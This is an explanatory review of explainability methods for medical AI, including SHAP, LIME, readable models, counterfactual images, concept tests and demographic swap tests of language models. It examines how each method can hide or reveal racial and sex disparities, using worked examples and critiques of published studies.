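Models that use patient records should be easier to explain than models that use images, because every input has a name, such as age, blood pressure or insurance type. A feature score measures how much one of these inputs contributed to a prediction. If a model uses race, a list of scores should show it, but an input with a harmless name, such as postcode, can carry much of the same information.

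### How SHAP and LIME calculate scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a popular tool that adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

The software reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For input i, it is:

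φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is its size, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected prediction given only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion such sets, so software usually approximates the answer. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, assumes that the inputs are independent (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022), which is rarely true of patient records.

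LIME, an older tool, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, counting the copies most like the original record more heavily. The formula's weights are the feature scores. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, while LIME does not guarantee this.

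### Two inputs, calculated by hand

Suppose a model predicts hospital admission from whether a patient has severe disease and whether the patient saw a specialist last year. Half of all patients have severe disease, half saw a specialist, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction is 25%.

For a severely ill patient who saw no specialist, the model predicts 20%. If the software knows only that she is severely ill, it expects 35%, the average of 50% and 20%. If it knows only that she saw no specialist, it expects 15%. Her scores, in percentage points, are:

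severe disease: ½ × (35 − 25) + ½ × (20 − 15) = 7.5

specialist visit: ½ × (15 − 25) + ½ × (20 − 35) = −12.5

They add up to −5, the difference between her prediction and the average. The table shows the scores for all four kinds of patient.

| Severe disease | Saw a specialist | Predicted risk | Score for severe disease | Score for specialist visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
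| Yes | No | 20% | 7.5 | −12.5 |
| No | Yes | 20% | −12.5 | 7.5 |
| No | No | 10% | −7.5 | −7.5 |

Now suppose the patients are split equally between two racial groups. Severe disease is equally common in both, but 80% of Group A and only 20% of Group B saw a specialist. The average predicted risk is then 31% in Group A and 19% in Group B. A programme that accepts patients with a predicted risk of at least 30% takes 80% of the severely ill patients in Group A and 20% of those in Group B.

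No entry in the table refers to race. A doctor who reads that a patient's risk is lower because the patient saw no specialist may find this reasonable, since people who see specialists are often sicker. The scores are correct, and nobody has tried to hide anything.

### Why the usual summaries miss the gap

Even when race is an input, its score depends on which version of SHAP is used. If the model ignores race, the version that treats inputs as independent gives race a score of zero. Versions that account for links between inputs give it a score of −3.5 for the severely ill patient in Group B who saw no specialist. This score is the average effect of adding race across the six possible orders of the three inputs. In two orders, race comes first and lowers the expected prediction from 25% to 19%. In one, it comes after severe disease and lowers the expected prediction from 35% to 26%. In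 the other three, the input for specialist visits has already been added, so race changes nothing. The average is (−6 − 6 − 9)/6 = −3.5.

Both scores are correct. One is zero because the model's formula does not use race, and the other is −3.5 because race gives information about specialist visits. But a reader could easily conclude from the zero that the model treats the groups alike, or from the −3.5 that it uses race directly.

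Researchers often summarise SHAP by averaging the absolute values of each input's scores. In the example, this average for the specialist visit is 10 points in both groups. When the signs are kept, the averages are +6 in Group A and −6 in Group B, and the difference between them is the entire 12-point gap.

Some researchers treat similar scores across groups as evidence of fairness. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* compared the size of the scores, and the correlation between each input and its score, across racial groups. It found few differences and described this as "reinforcing the fairness" of the model. In the invented model, the specialist visit would pass both checks even though it accounts for the entire gap, because the correlation between the visit and its score is also the same in each group. The Alzheimer's model may well be fair,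 but these checks can't show that it is.

Averaging feature scores within each group, with their signs kept, works better. *Explainable machine learning for health disparities* did this for models of type 2 diabetes, which predicted the highest risk for Black participants and the lowest for white participants. Such averages can show which inputs contribute to a gap in predicted risk, but not whether the gap reflects a real difference in illness.

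An average over all patients can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose an input lowers the predicted risk by 10 points for the 5% of patients who have it, and has no other effect. The average size of its score over all patients is only 0.95 points, so it would probably rank low.

### Feature scores compared with measured gaps

An input that ranks low in a feature-score analysis can still matter to a model's predictions. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital, one with race as an input and one without. Both had an AUROC of 0.84. In the SHAP analysis, the patient's main complaint mattered most by far, and race made only a "modest contribution". The table shows how many of the admitted patients each network identified.

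| Patients | Share whom doctors admitted | Identified without race | Identified with race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 43% | 65% | 65% |
| Black | 29% | 54% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 25% | 49% | 39% |

Adding race made the network miss about 735 more of the 7,113 admissions of Black patients in the test data. It lowered their predicted risk by only about 3 points on average, but this pushed many patients below the threshold. The network also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

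The label records whether a doctor admitted the patient, so the lower predictions for Black patients could mean that they were less ill or that doctors admitted them less often for the same illness. SHAP can't distinguish between these explanations, because it divides the prediction among the input features and doesn't test what the label measures.

The network without race still identified a smaller share of admitted Black patients than of admitted white patients, a gap of 11 percentage points, although race could not appear in its feature scores. *FAIM*, which describes a method for making interpretable models fairer, reports a similar result in emergency records from the same hospital. Leaving out race and sex reduced the racial gap in true positive rates from 25 points to 13, and the paper's method reduced it to 12. Proxies for race or the different admission rates could explain the remaining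 gap.

In *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to choose inputs for models that predicted deaths in hospital among 88,084 patients with high blood pressure. Neither sex nor race was among the 30 inputs with the highest SHAP scores. The researchers then retrained the models on only those 30 inputs. For the most accurate model, the difference in error rates between men and women was 0.058 with all inputs and 0.036 with the top 30, so a small gap remained without sex as an input.

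Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing inputs this way may make models fairer. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the difference grew from 0.026 to 0.044 in one of their neural networks. They did not measure gaps by race.

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, using models that predicted deaths in hospital from 43,005 intensive care stays. They tested whether the demographic inputs with the highest scores were also those with the worst performance for some group. This was true with two tools, DeepLift and DeepLiftShap. Age had the highest score and the lowest AUROC for its worst-off group, while ethnicity and sex had low scores and smaller gaps between groups. The other tools showed no obvious connection, and neither did two other measures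 of fairness.

Even the positive result has another explanation. Groups with higher death rates had lower AUROCs (correlation −0.92). Age strongly predicts death, so it would have a high score and divide patients into groups with very different death rates whether or not the model used it unfairly. The comparison also included only five demographic attributes.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the tools identified the inputs that mattered, by removing the highest-scoring inputs, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it became. For their most accurate model, the AUROC averaged about 0.92 when they removed inputs in the order given by a sampling version of the Shapley value, and about the same when they removed them at random. With the best tool, ArchDetect, it averaged 0.81. This result is a good reason not to rely on a single ranking, although it may partly reflect redundancy,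 since the records contained many hourly measurements and one from a neighbouring hour can often replace a missing one.

### When scores exposed a mistake

Feature scores have helped developers find faults that AUROC did not reveal. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 90 days. SHAP plots showed that patients with longer previous stays for respiratory illness had a lower predicted risk, which surprised the doctors. The developers found that they had counted the 90 days from admission instead of discharge, so patients who were still in hospital after 90 days counted as not having returned.

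SHAP exposed a faulty label here because the fault reversed a relationship that doctors understood. A label such as cost doesn't usually reverse these relationships, because sicker patients still cost more in both racial groups, so every score points in the expected direction.

Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, looked for subtler signs of bias in the records of 112,872 patients in the Netherlands. Their model missed 34.9% of hospitalisations among patients with a non-Western migration background and 33.3% among Dutch patients. Although this gap was small, cancer predicted hospitalisation more strongly in the non-Western group and contributed less to the model's missed cases. Parsons and colleagues suggest that patients in this group may take part in screening less often and be diagnosed later, when the disease is worse.

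This is only a hypothesis, because the study had no data on how advanced the cancers were. The scores also depend on how common a diagnosis is, and 5.6% of the Dutch patients had a recorded cancer, compared with 2.6% of the others. The stronger link between cancer and hospitalisation appeared in the weights of two regression models, which the researchers could read without SHAP.

### Explanations that fit some groups less well

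Tools such as LIME explain a complicated model by approximating it with a simpler one, and the approximation may be worse for some patients. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* using fidelity, or how closely the simple model's predictions match the original's.

An imitation can hide a disparity completely even if it is usually right. Let B₁ and B₀ be the shares of two groups that the original model flags, and E₁ and E₀ the shares that the imitation flags. Then:

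E₁ − E₀ = (B₁ − B₀) + [(E₁ − B₁) − (E₀ − B₀)]

Suppose the original flags 30% of men and 20% of women, and the imitation flags 25% of each. The second part of the formula is then −10 points, which cancels the original's 10-point gap. The imitation could still agree with the original on 95% of patients.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four explanation methods on data on intensive care, income, law students and reoffending. The largest gaps between groups were outside medicine. When LIME explained a neural network, it matched the network's answers about 21 percentage points less often for one racial group of law students than for students overall. Among the 21,139 intensive care patients, the difference between men and women was only 1.4 points. A small decision tree that imitated a regression model on the same data had a gap of 1.2 points in accuracy but 8.1 points in AUROC. The study did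 not compare racial groups in the medical data, so it gives little evidence of how large such gaps are in hospitals.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its scores always add up to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to a few inputs, as people often do to make an explanation readable. The invented model above shows that scores can reproduce every prediction exactly and still not draw attention to a disparity.

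The inputs revealed patients' sex even when sex was not one of them. Keeping only ten inputs that carried little information about sex reduced the gaps in accuracy to between 0 and 0.6 points, but gaps in AUROC of up to 6.6 points remained. Training the imitations to do better on difficult cases or on smaller groups helped in only some datasets.

People can also deliberately make feature scores look innocuous, a practice known as fairwashing. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that, whichever tool is used, observational data cannot establish whether an explanation is fair unless we also make assumptions about what causes what.

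### A pneumonia model that people could read

Developers can build a model that people can read directly, so that they don't need a second model that imitates it. The best-known medical example began in the 1990s, when researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that low-risk patients could recover at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, versus 0.77 for logistic regression.

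Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using the pattern to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

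The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. The team chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs:

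log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_jk f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve or a heat map that a doctor can inspect. Adding one point to the log-odds raises a risk of 10% to about 23%, which is roughly the effect of a fever above 41.5°C. On 14,199 patients, of whom 11% died, the model had an AUROC of 0.858. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, scored 0.846.

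The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too got faster or more aggressive care. The earlier project had not noticed these two patterns. A developer can set the curve for any of these features to zero or redraw it without changing the others.

### Rudin's argument and its limits

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that doesn't match the model perfectly must be wrong for some patients, and one that does could replace the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

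In a second test on patient records, Caruana and colleagues predicted hospital readmission with an AUROC of 0.783 using a readable model and 0.784 using the best black box. With so little accuracy to gain from the black box, a hospital has a good reason to prefer the model it can inspect. The case for readable models is weaker for X-rays, because a single pixel means little by itself and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each one.

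An interpretable model is also less helpful when it has too many terms to read. The readmission model had more than 4,000, so the researchers showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. The most predictive terms counted recent visits to the hospital. One patient with 40 inpatient visits had a predicted risk of 93%. The curves for these terms look sensible, even though they give a lower risk to someone who is equally ill but has trouble getting to a hospital.

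A biased label is a more serious problem, because a readable model can reproduce it without looking wrong. Anyone can read a formula that predicts next year's cost from last year's, but nothing in it shows that some patients received too little care. Doctors caught the asthma pattern because they already knew asthma is dangerous, but they have no similar knowledge of how much a patient from each racial group ought to cost.

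The right correction also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) says the original pneumonia model is good for a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The records contain little evidence to guide that repair, because most of the people with asthma in them received intensive care. Setting the asthma curve to zero would treat asthma as harmless, which is still too optimistic. If the developers instead delete asthma and retrain the model, related inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over its effect.

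## Counterfactual images and concept tests

Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in those parts mattered. Counterfactual images and concept tests are meant to identify that feature. A counterfactual image is a generated version of a real image, changed just enough to alter the model's output. An expert can then compare the two and describe the difference. A concept test measures whether the model responds to a feature that someone has already named, such as a ruler in the picture.

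### Redrawing a photograph until the diagnosis changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of them were smartphone apps. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network, the generator, which takes a photograph and a target score and redraws the photograph to match. Its training minimises the sum of three penalties:

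loss = λ₁ × (looks unrealistic) + λ₂ × (differs from the original) + λ₃ × (misses the target score)

The weights λ set how much each penalty counts. The first penalty comes from a third network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The second is small if the generator can turn its altered image back into the original. The third comes from the classifier under examination, which scores the altered image.

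The generator then produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because any change the generator makes to every image will appear in both. The researchers discarded pairs with visible glitches and pairs with both images on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two blinded dermatologists independently described the differences in their own words, covering thousands of pairs between them.

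The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion. All but one of the classifiers consistently treated a darker lesion as more likely to be melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots and texture, and to how pink the whole picture was. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images without using the generator. One classifier scored the pinker images as more benign and one of the phone apps scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested.

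In ordinary clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference and was associated with malignant predictions. It was most prominent in a classifier trained only on images of light skin. If skin tone itself causes this, patients with dark skin could get more false alarms. However, poor lighting or camera settings can also darken a photograph, and the generator may not separate these effects from skin tone. The researchers consider either explanation a concern because many cameras are designed to get the colour of light skin right.

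A classifier's reasons can look sensible even when its diagnoses are inaccurate. One of the phone apps matched the dermatologists most closely on which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed melanoma more accurately.

### Eyeliner and other cues from outside the disease

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator with internal settings that each change one feature, such as the width of a blood vessel. The software raises and lowers each setting, records how much the classifier's output changes, and keeps the settings that most often change it by more than 0.15. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers then looks at the altered images and suggests what each setting does and why it might help the classifier.

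The researchers tried this on eight tasks with chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the front of the eye. Some of the results were reassuring. For example, the cataract classifier responded to the spoke-like streaks that doctors look for. Others came from outside the disease:

| Task | What raised the predicted probability | The panel's suggested explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
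| Low haemoglobin, from eye photographs | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| High blood sugar, from eye photographs | A thinner pale ring around the cornea, which is usually a sign of youth | The screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are healthier |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | A change in exposure | Sicker patients more often have bedside X-rays, whose exposure varies more |
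| Black race, from chest X-rays | More conspicuous bones, smaller upper lungs and a lower collarbone | Bone density, differences in lung disease or its diagnosis, and the mix of bedside and standing X-rays |

The paper is inconsistent about how the exposure cue affects the score. Its results section attributes higher scores to darker, overexposed images, while its summary attributes them to underexposure.

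The blood sugar result is a care-related cue, because it depends on which patients the programme kept. A clinic without that referral rule could get worse predictions for its older patients. The race results suggest some features that could be the signal networks detect in chest X-rays, but they come from a network trained to predict race, so they do not show that any disease model uses the same features.

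Lang and colleagues describe all these explanations as hypotheses, because their method was not designed to establish causes. They also found changes that the experts could see but not explain. A race signal made of many faint differences might well be one of these.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

The main weakness of counterfactual images is that a generator may change several correlated features together. Suppose a classifier detects an enlarged heart and ignores everything else. In its training images, patients with enlarged hearts are usually old, so the generator draws a larger heart along with a curved spine and thinner bones. The classifier's score rises from 0.30 to 0.70. An expert who compares the images could reasonably conclude that the classifier uses age as a shortcut, although changing the spine and bones alone would have left the score at 0.30.

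Checking that the altered image gets the intended score does not show which change mattered, because it tests all the changes at once. The design of the generator can make the problem worse. In the earlier method that DeGrave, Cai and colleagues adapted, the network that judged realism compared each altered image with real images that had received the target score. If those images often contained rulers, training could push the generator to draw rulers even if they had no effect on the classifier. The newer version avoids this by comparing altered images with all real images. The researchers say that every difference within a pair therefore affects the classifier's output. That seems too strong, since their generators may still change features together. Their colour-shifting experiment is good evidence for the one feature they could alter separately.

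Realistic images and agreement among experts show that people can see a change clearly, but they also do not establish that it caused the change in the model's score. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, eye specialists could hardly tell counterfactual images from real ones. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* reports strong agreement between readers about treatment-related cues in generated chest X-rays, with a kappa of at least 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement).

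If researchers already suspect an attribute, they can ask the generator to change only that. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) makes 16 versions of each patient's chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. For a classifier with output f, the effect of sex on one patient's score is:

effect = f(X-ray redrawn as male) − f(X-ray redrawn as female)

If a classifier adds 0.1 to every man's score, the AUROC within each sex does not change, but redrawing any patient's image as the other sex would change the score by 0.1. But the generator must hold the disease constant. If men in its training data had more fluid around the lungs, it might add fluid whenever it redraws a woman as a man, and the classifier would be right to raise the score. The paper's generator therefore treats fluid as a separate cause of the image's appearance, alongside sex, age, race and lung size.

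*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tested this approach with a planted shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid on X-rays, with the view linked to the diagnosis at ten different strengths, and then redrew each test image in another view. The changes in the predictions exposed shortcuts that accuracy had not revealed. Adding counterfactual images to the training data made the classifiers rely less on the view. The researchers tested this with a different generator from the one used in training, because a classifier could otherwise look robust by learning patterns specific to that generator.

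### Measuring sensitivity to a named concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) needs no generator. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), with examples such as testing whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the numbers in one of the network's layers. This is the same procedure as training a probe. The concept vector v is the direction in which the classifier's "striped" score rises fastest.

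The next step is what distinguishes TCAV from a probe. For each zebra picture x, the software calculates how the network's zebra score h would change if the layer's numbers a(x) moved slightly in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Random pictures also produce a direction, so the researchers typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random sets and check that the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The score uses only the sign of S(x), so a concept that raises every prediction very slightly scores 1, the same as a concept that determines the diagnosis.

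In principle, TCAV can distinguish a model that relies on group membership from one that only encodes it. The earlier model has two internal numbers, and its disease score is h₁ + h₂. If the groups' averages are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the direction between them is (1, −1), and the score's sensitivity along that direction is 1 − 1 = 0. TCAV correctly shows that group membership does not affect the score, even though a probe identifies everyone's group.

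But TCAV can also miss a real shortcut. Suppose the averages are (3, 3) and (1, 3), so that group membership does raise the disease score. Illness raises both numbers equally, so a classifier trained to recognise the group does best by subtracting one from the other, which cancels out the illness. Its direction is again (1, −1), and the sensitivity is zero. The difference between the averages, (2, 0), gives a sensitivity of 2 and reveals the shortcut. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe this problem and recommend a concept vector based on covariance, which for two groups equals the difference between their averages. The drawback is that the averages will also differ if one group is more ill.

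The examples also determine what the concept means. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues defined a concept with pictures of chief executives, then ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, and the top three were pinstripes. Similarly, a "Black patient" concept built from X-rays could partly mean "bedside X-ray" if the examples were taken at the bedside. Popoola and Sheppard add that concepts defined with images from the majority population may fit minority patients less well.

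### Concept bottleneck models and what leaks through them

Developers can instead build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named findings ĉ from the image x, then predicts the diagnosis ŷ from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A doctor can read the list and correct a wrong entry. If race and sex are not on it, they would seem to have no way of reaching the diagnosis. Unfortunately, they can travel inside the other entries. Suppose one concept is "fluid around the lung", and the first stage gives these values:

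| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No fluid | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept score classifies every patient correctly. But a second stage that flags patients who score above 0.85 will flag every man with fluid and no woman with fluid. Training could produce this pattern if doctors had recorded the disease less often in women.

Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as the predicted concept Ĉ revealing more about the label Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. The risk depends on how the second stage is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training it on the true concepts, on the predictions of a finished first stage, or together with the first stage. Only the first option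 keeps the predicted values out of the second stage's training, so that stage cannot learn to exploit them.

Rounding each concept to yes or no would stop the leak in the table, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker leak can remain. Some models also have a bypass that sends unnamed information from the image straight to the final stage, and removing the bypass can make them much less accurate.

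A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts do not explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on one of its benchmarks. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Finding an artefact and training it away

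Reveal2Revise combines several of these tools in a cycle that finds a shortcut, learns a direction for it, corrects the model and tests it again. Pahde and colleagues applied an extended version to skin lesions, images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms.

The software calculates how much each internal unit contributed to each prediction and groups images with similar patterns of contribution. A person then inspects the unusual groups. This is how the researchers found models responding to rulers and sticking plasters beside skin lesions, and to pacemakers in X-rays of enlarged hearts. They also trained a concept vector on a few examples of an artefact and used it to rank the remaining images. A person checked the top-ranked images and corrected their labels, and the researchers then refitted the vector. This revealed artefacts that earlier labelling had missed.

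The correction that worked best on the ResNet50 networks continues the training with an added penalty:

loss = diagnostic error + λ × (∇h · v)²

The term in brackets is the TCAV sensitivity, so the penalty discourages any response to the artefact. To measure the effect, the researchers planted an artefact in 10% or 20% of the training images of one class, then added it to every test image. The table shows accuracy on those test images before and after the correction.

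| Planted artefact | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark circle around skin lesions | 28% → 76% | 25% → 64% | 27% → 31% |
| Timestamp on gut images | 62% → 96% | 67% → 95% | 42% → 42% |
| Brighter chest X-rays | 44% → 79% | 53% → 82% | 25% → 31% |

Accuracy on images without the artefact changed by at most 3 percentage points. For electrocardiograms with planted noise, the correction cut false alarms for a thickened heart muscle from 43% to 9%.

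The vision transformers, a newer type of network, still made nearly as many mistakes when the artefact was present, even though their measured sensitivity to it fell to 0.00 in all three cases. They had stopped responding to the concept vector but presumably detected the artefact in other ways. A concept test that finds no sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcut. A different correction, which penalises attention to the artefact's exact location, worked better on both types of network. With it, the transformers reached 59% accuracy for the circle and 54% for the timestamp, and VGG16 reached 73% and 96%. However, it cannot handle a cue with no location, such as brightness.

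These retraining experiments did not include a demographic attribute, and race or sex would probably be harder to handle. The planted noise was in half of the training recordings for its diagnosis, which made it too common for the search for unusual groups of recordings to flag. A cue for sex could escape notice for the same reason. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a network may represent the colours of a melanoma and natural skin tone together, so removing one could damage the other. One of their simpler corrections, which subtracts the concept vector from the network's internal numbers, cut VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 85% to 42%.

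### Demographic shortcuts that nobody suspected

TCAV and concept bottlenecks cannot search for an unknown shortcut, because someone has to name the concepts first. Some newer tools, such as *ConceptScope* (2025) and *CUBIC* (2025), can look for bias without a list of suspected concepts. *ConceptScope* reports previously unrecognised biases in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Both tools depend on CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text, and *CUBIC* warns that this limits its use in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

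The dermatologists who examined the skin-lesion classifiers noticed the effect of darker surrounding skin without being told to look for it. This is an advantage over concept tests, which require someone to name the concept first. But an earlier study had found that such classifiers perform worse on dark skin, so the counterfactual images suggested a mechanism for a known problem.

The eyeliner result comes closest to an unsuspected demographic shortcut. Thicker eyeliner also raised the network's predicted probability that the patient was a woman, which supports the panel's view that makeup was acting as a sign of sex. However, the researchers had trained the network to predict sex as well as haemoglobin, which may have led it to pick up the cue. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would show whether the makeup itself changes the haemoglobin prediction. Researchers could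 then check whether the model misses more cases of low haemoglobin in men and in women who wear no makeup.

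## Written reasoning and internal features in language models

Language models such as GPT-5 can read a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, treatment or level of urgency, and explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Their internal numbers are as hard to read as an image model's, but a tool called a sparse autoencoder can break them down into features that people can try to interpret. Researchers can check both kinds of explanation fairly directly by changing the word that states a patient's race and seeing whether the answer changes.

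### Diagnoses for patients who differ only in race or sex

In a demographic swap, researchers write versions of the same case that differ only in the patient's race or sex. They test each version several times because a language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the answers differ consistently between versions, the edited words must be the cause.

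Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested for bias using 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each case, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes. They gave these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with either the images or a written description of them, and tried three prompts. In the basic prompt, they asked the model for the most probable diagnosis. In the self-consistency prompt, they asked it to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and in the chain-of-thought prompt, they asked it to think step by step. They ran every combination three times, which produced 123,552 responses.

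The researchers compared accuracy between every pair of racial groups and between the sexes. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, about 5% of comparisons should be significant even if the models ignore race and sex.

| Prompt | Comparisons | Significant differences | Number expected by chance |
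| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 96 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Self-consistency | 96 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Chain of thought | 96 | 0 | 4.8 |
| All three | 288 | 14 | 14.4 |

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex biases, and that chain-of-thought prompting may reduce them. The first conclusion seems too strong, because the total number of significant differences is what chance would produce. The models were less accurate for Black patients in four of the ten significant racial differences, but ten results are too few to support a firm conclusion.

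With chain of thought, none of the 96 comparisons was significant. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be below 1%. But each group appears in several comparisons, so significant results tend to cluster, which makes a zero less surprising. The largest difference in accuracy between racial groups of the same sex was still 2.5 percentage points with chain of thought, compared with 3.5 with the basic prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before they answer without being prompted to, so the basic prompt may not have tested them without reasoning.

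The study has other limits. The cases were online before the models' training data ended, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. In the tests with images, the researchers changed the patient's race and sex in the text but kept the original patient's images, which may have contradicted the edited text.

### Urgency ratings that favour Black patients

Two patients can get equally accurate diagnoses and still wait for different lengths of time. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested how language models rate the urgency of emergency patients' cases. They took 120 cases from a Boston hospital's records and inserted a race into each, changing "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five openly available models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, rated every version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs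 resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

The researchers also built teams from five copies of the same model. The copies first answered separately. Over two rounds, they then read some or all of each other's answers and revised their own. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. The table shows the changes in the separate answers, then the average gap in the teams' decisions, with and without an instruction to avoid bias.

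| Model | Ratings that changed with race | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Team gap (levels) | Team gap with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

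When a rating changed, it was usually more urgent for the Black patient. The average gap was small. A gap of 0.05 would result if the label moved one Black patient in 20 up by one level. But the direction was consistent. Wang and colleagues tried four patterns of communication with each model, and the Black version got the more urgent average rating in all 20 combinations. They ran each combination three times, and the Black version's average rating was more urgent in 57 of the 60 runs and equal in the other three. All the runs used the same 120 cases, so the results are stronger evidence against random variation in the answers than they are evidence of what would happen with other patients.

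Hispanic and Asian patients also got more urgent ratings than white patients in nearly all the combinations. These ratings were compared with the white version, not with one that leaves race out, so they do not show whether the other labels raise the urgency or "White" lowers it.

Wang and colleagues argue that more urgent care for Black patients is a harm, because an emergency department has limited staff and beds and the extra urgency depends on a label instead of on illness. It might otherwise seem harmless, or even a useful correction for past neglect.

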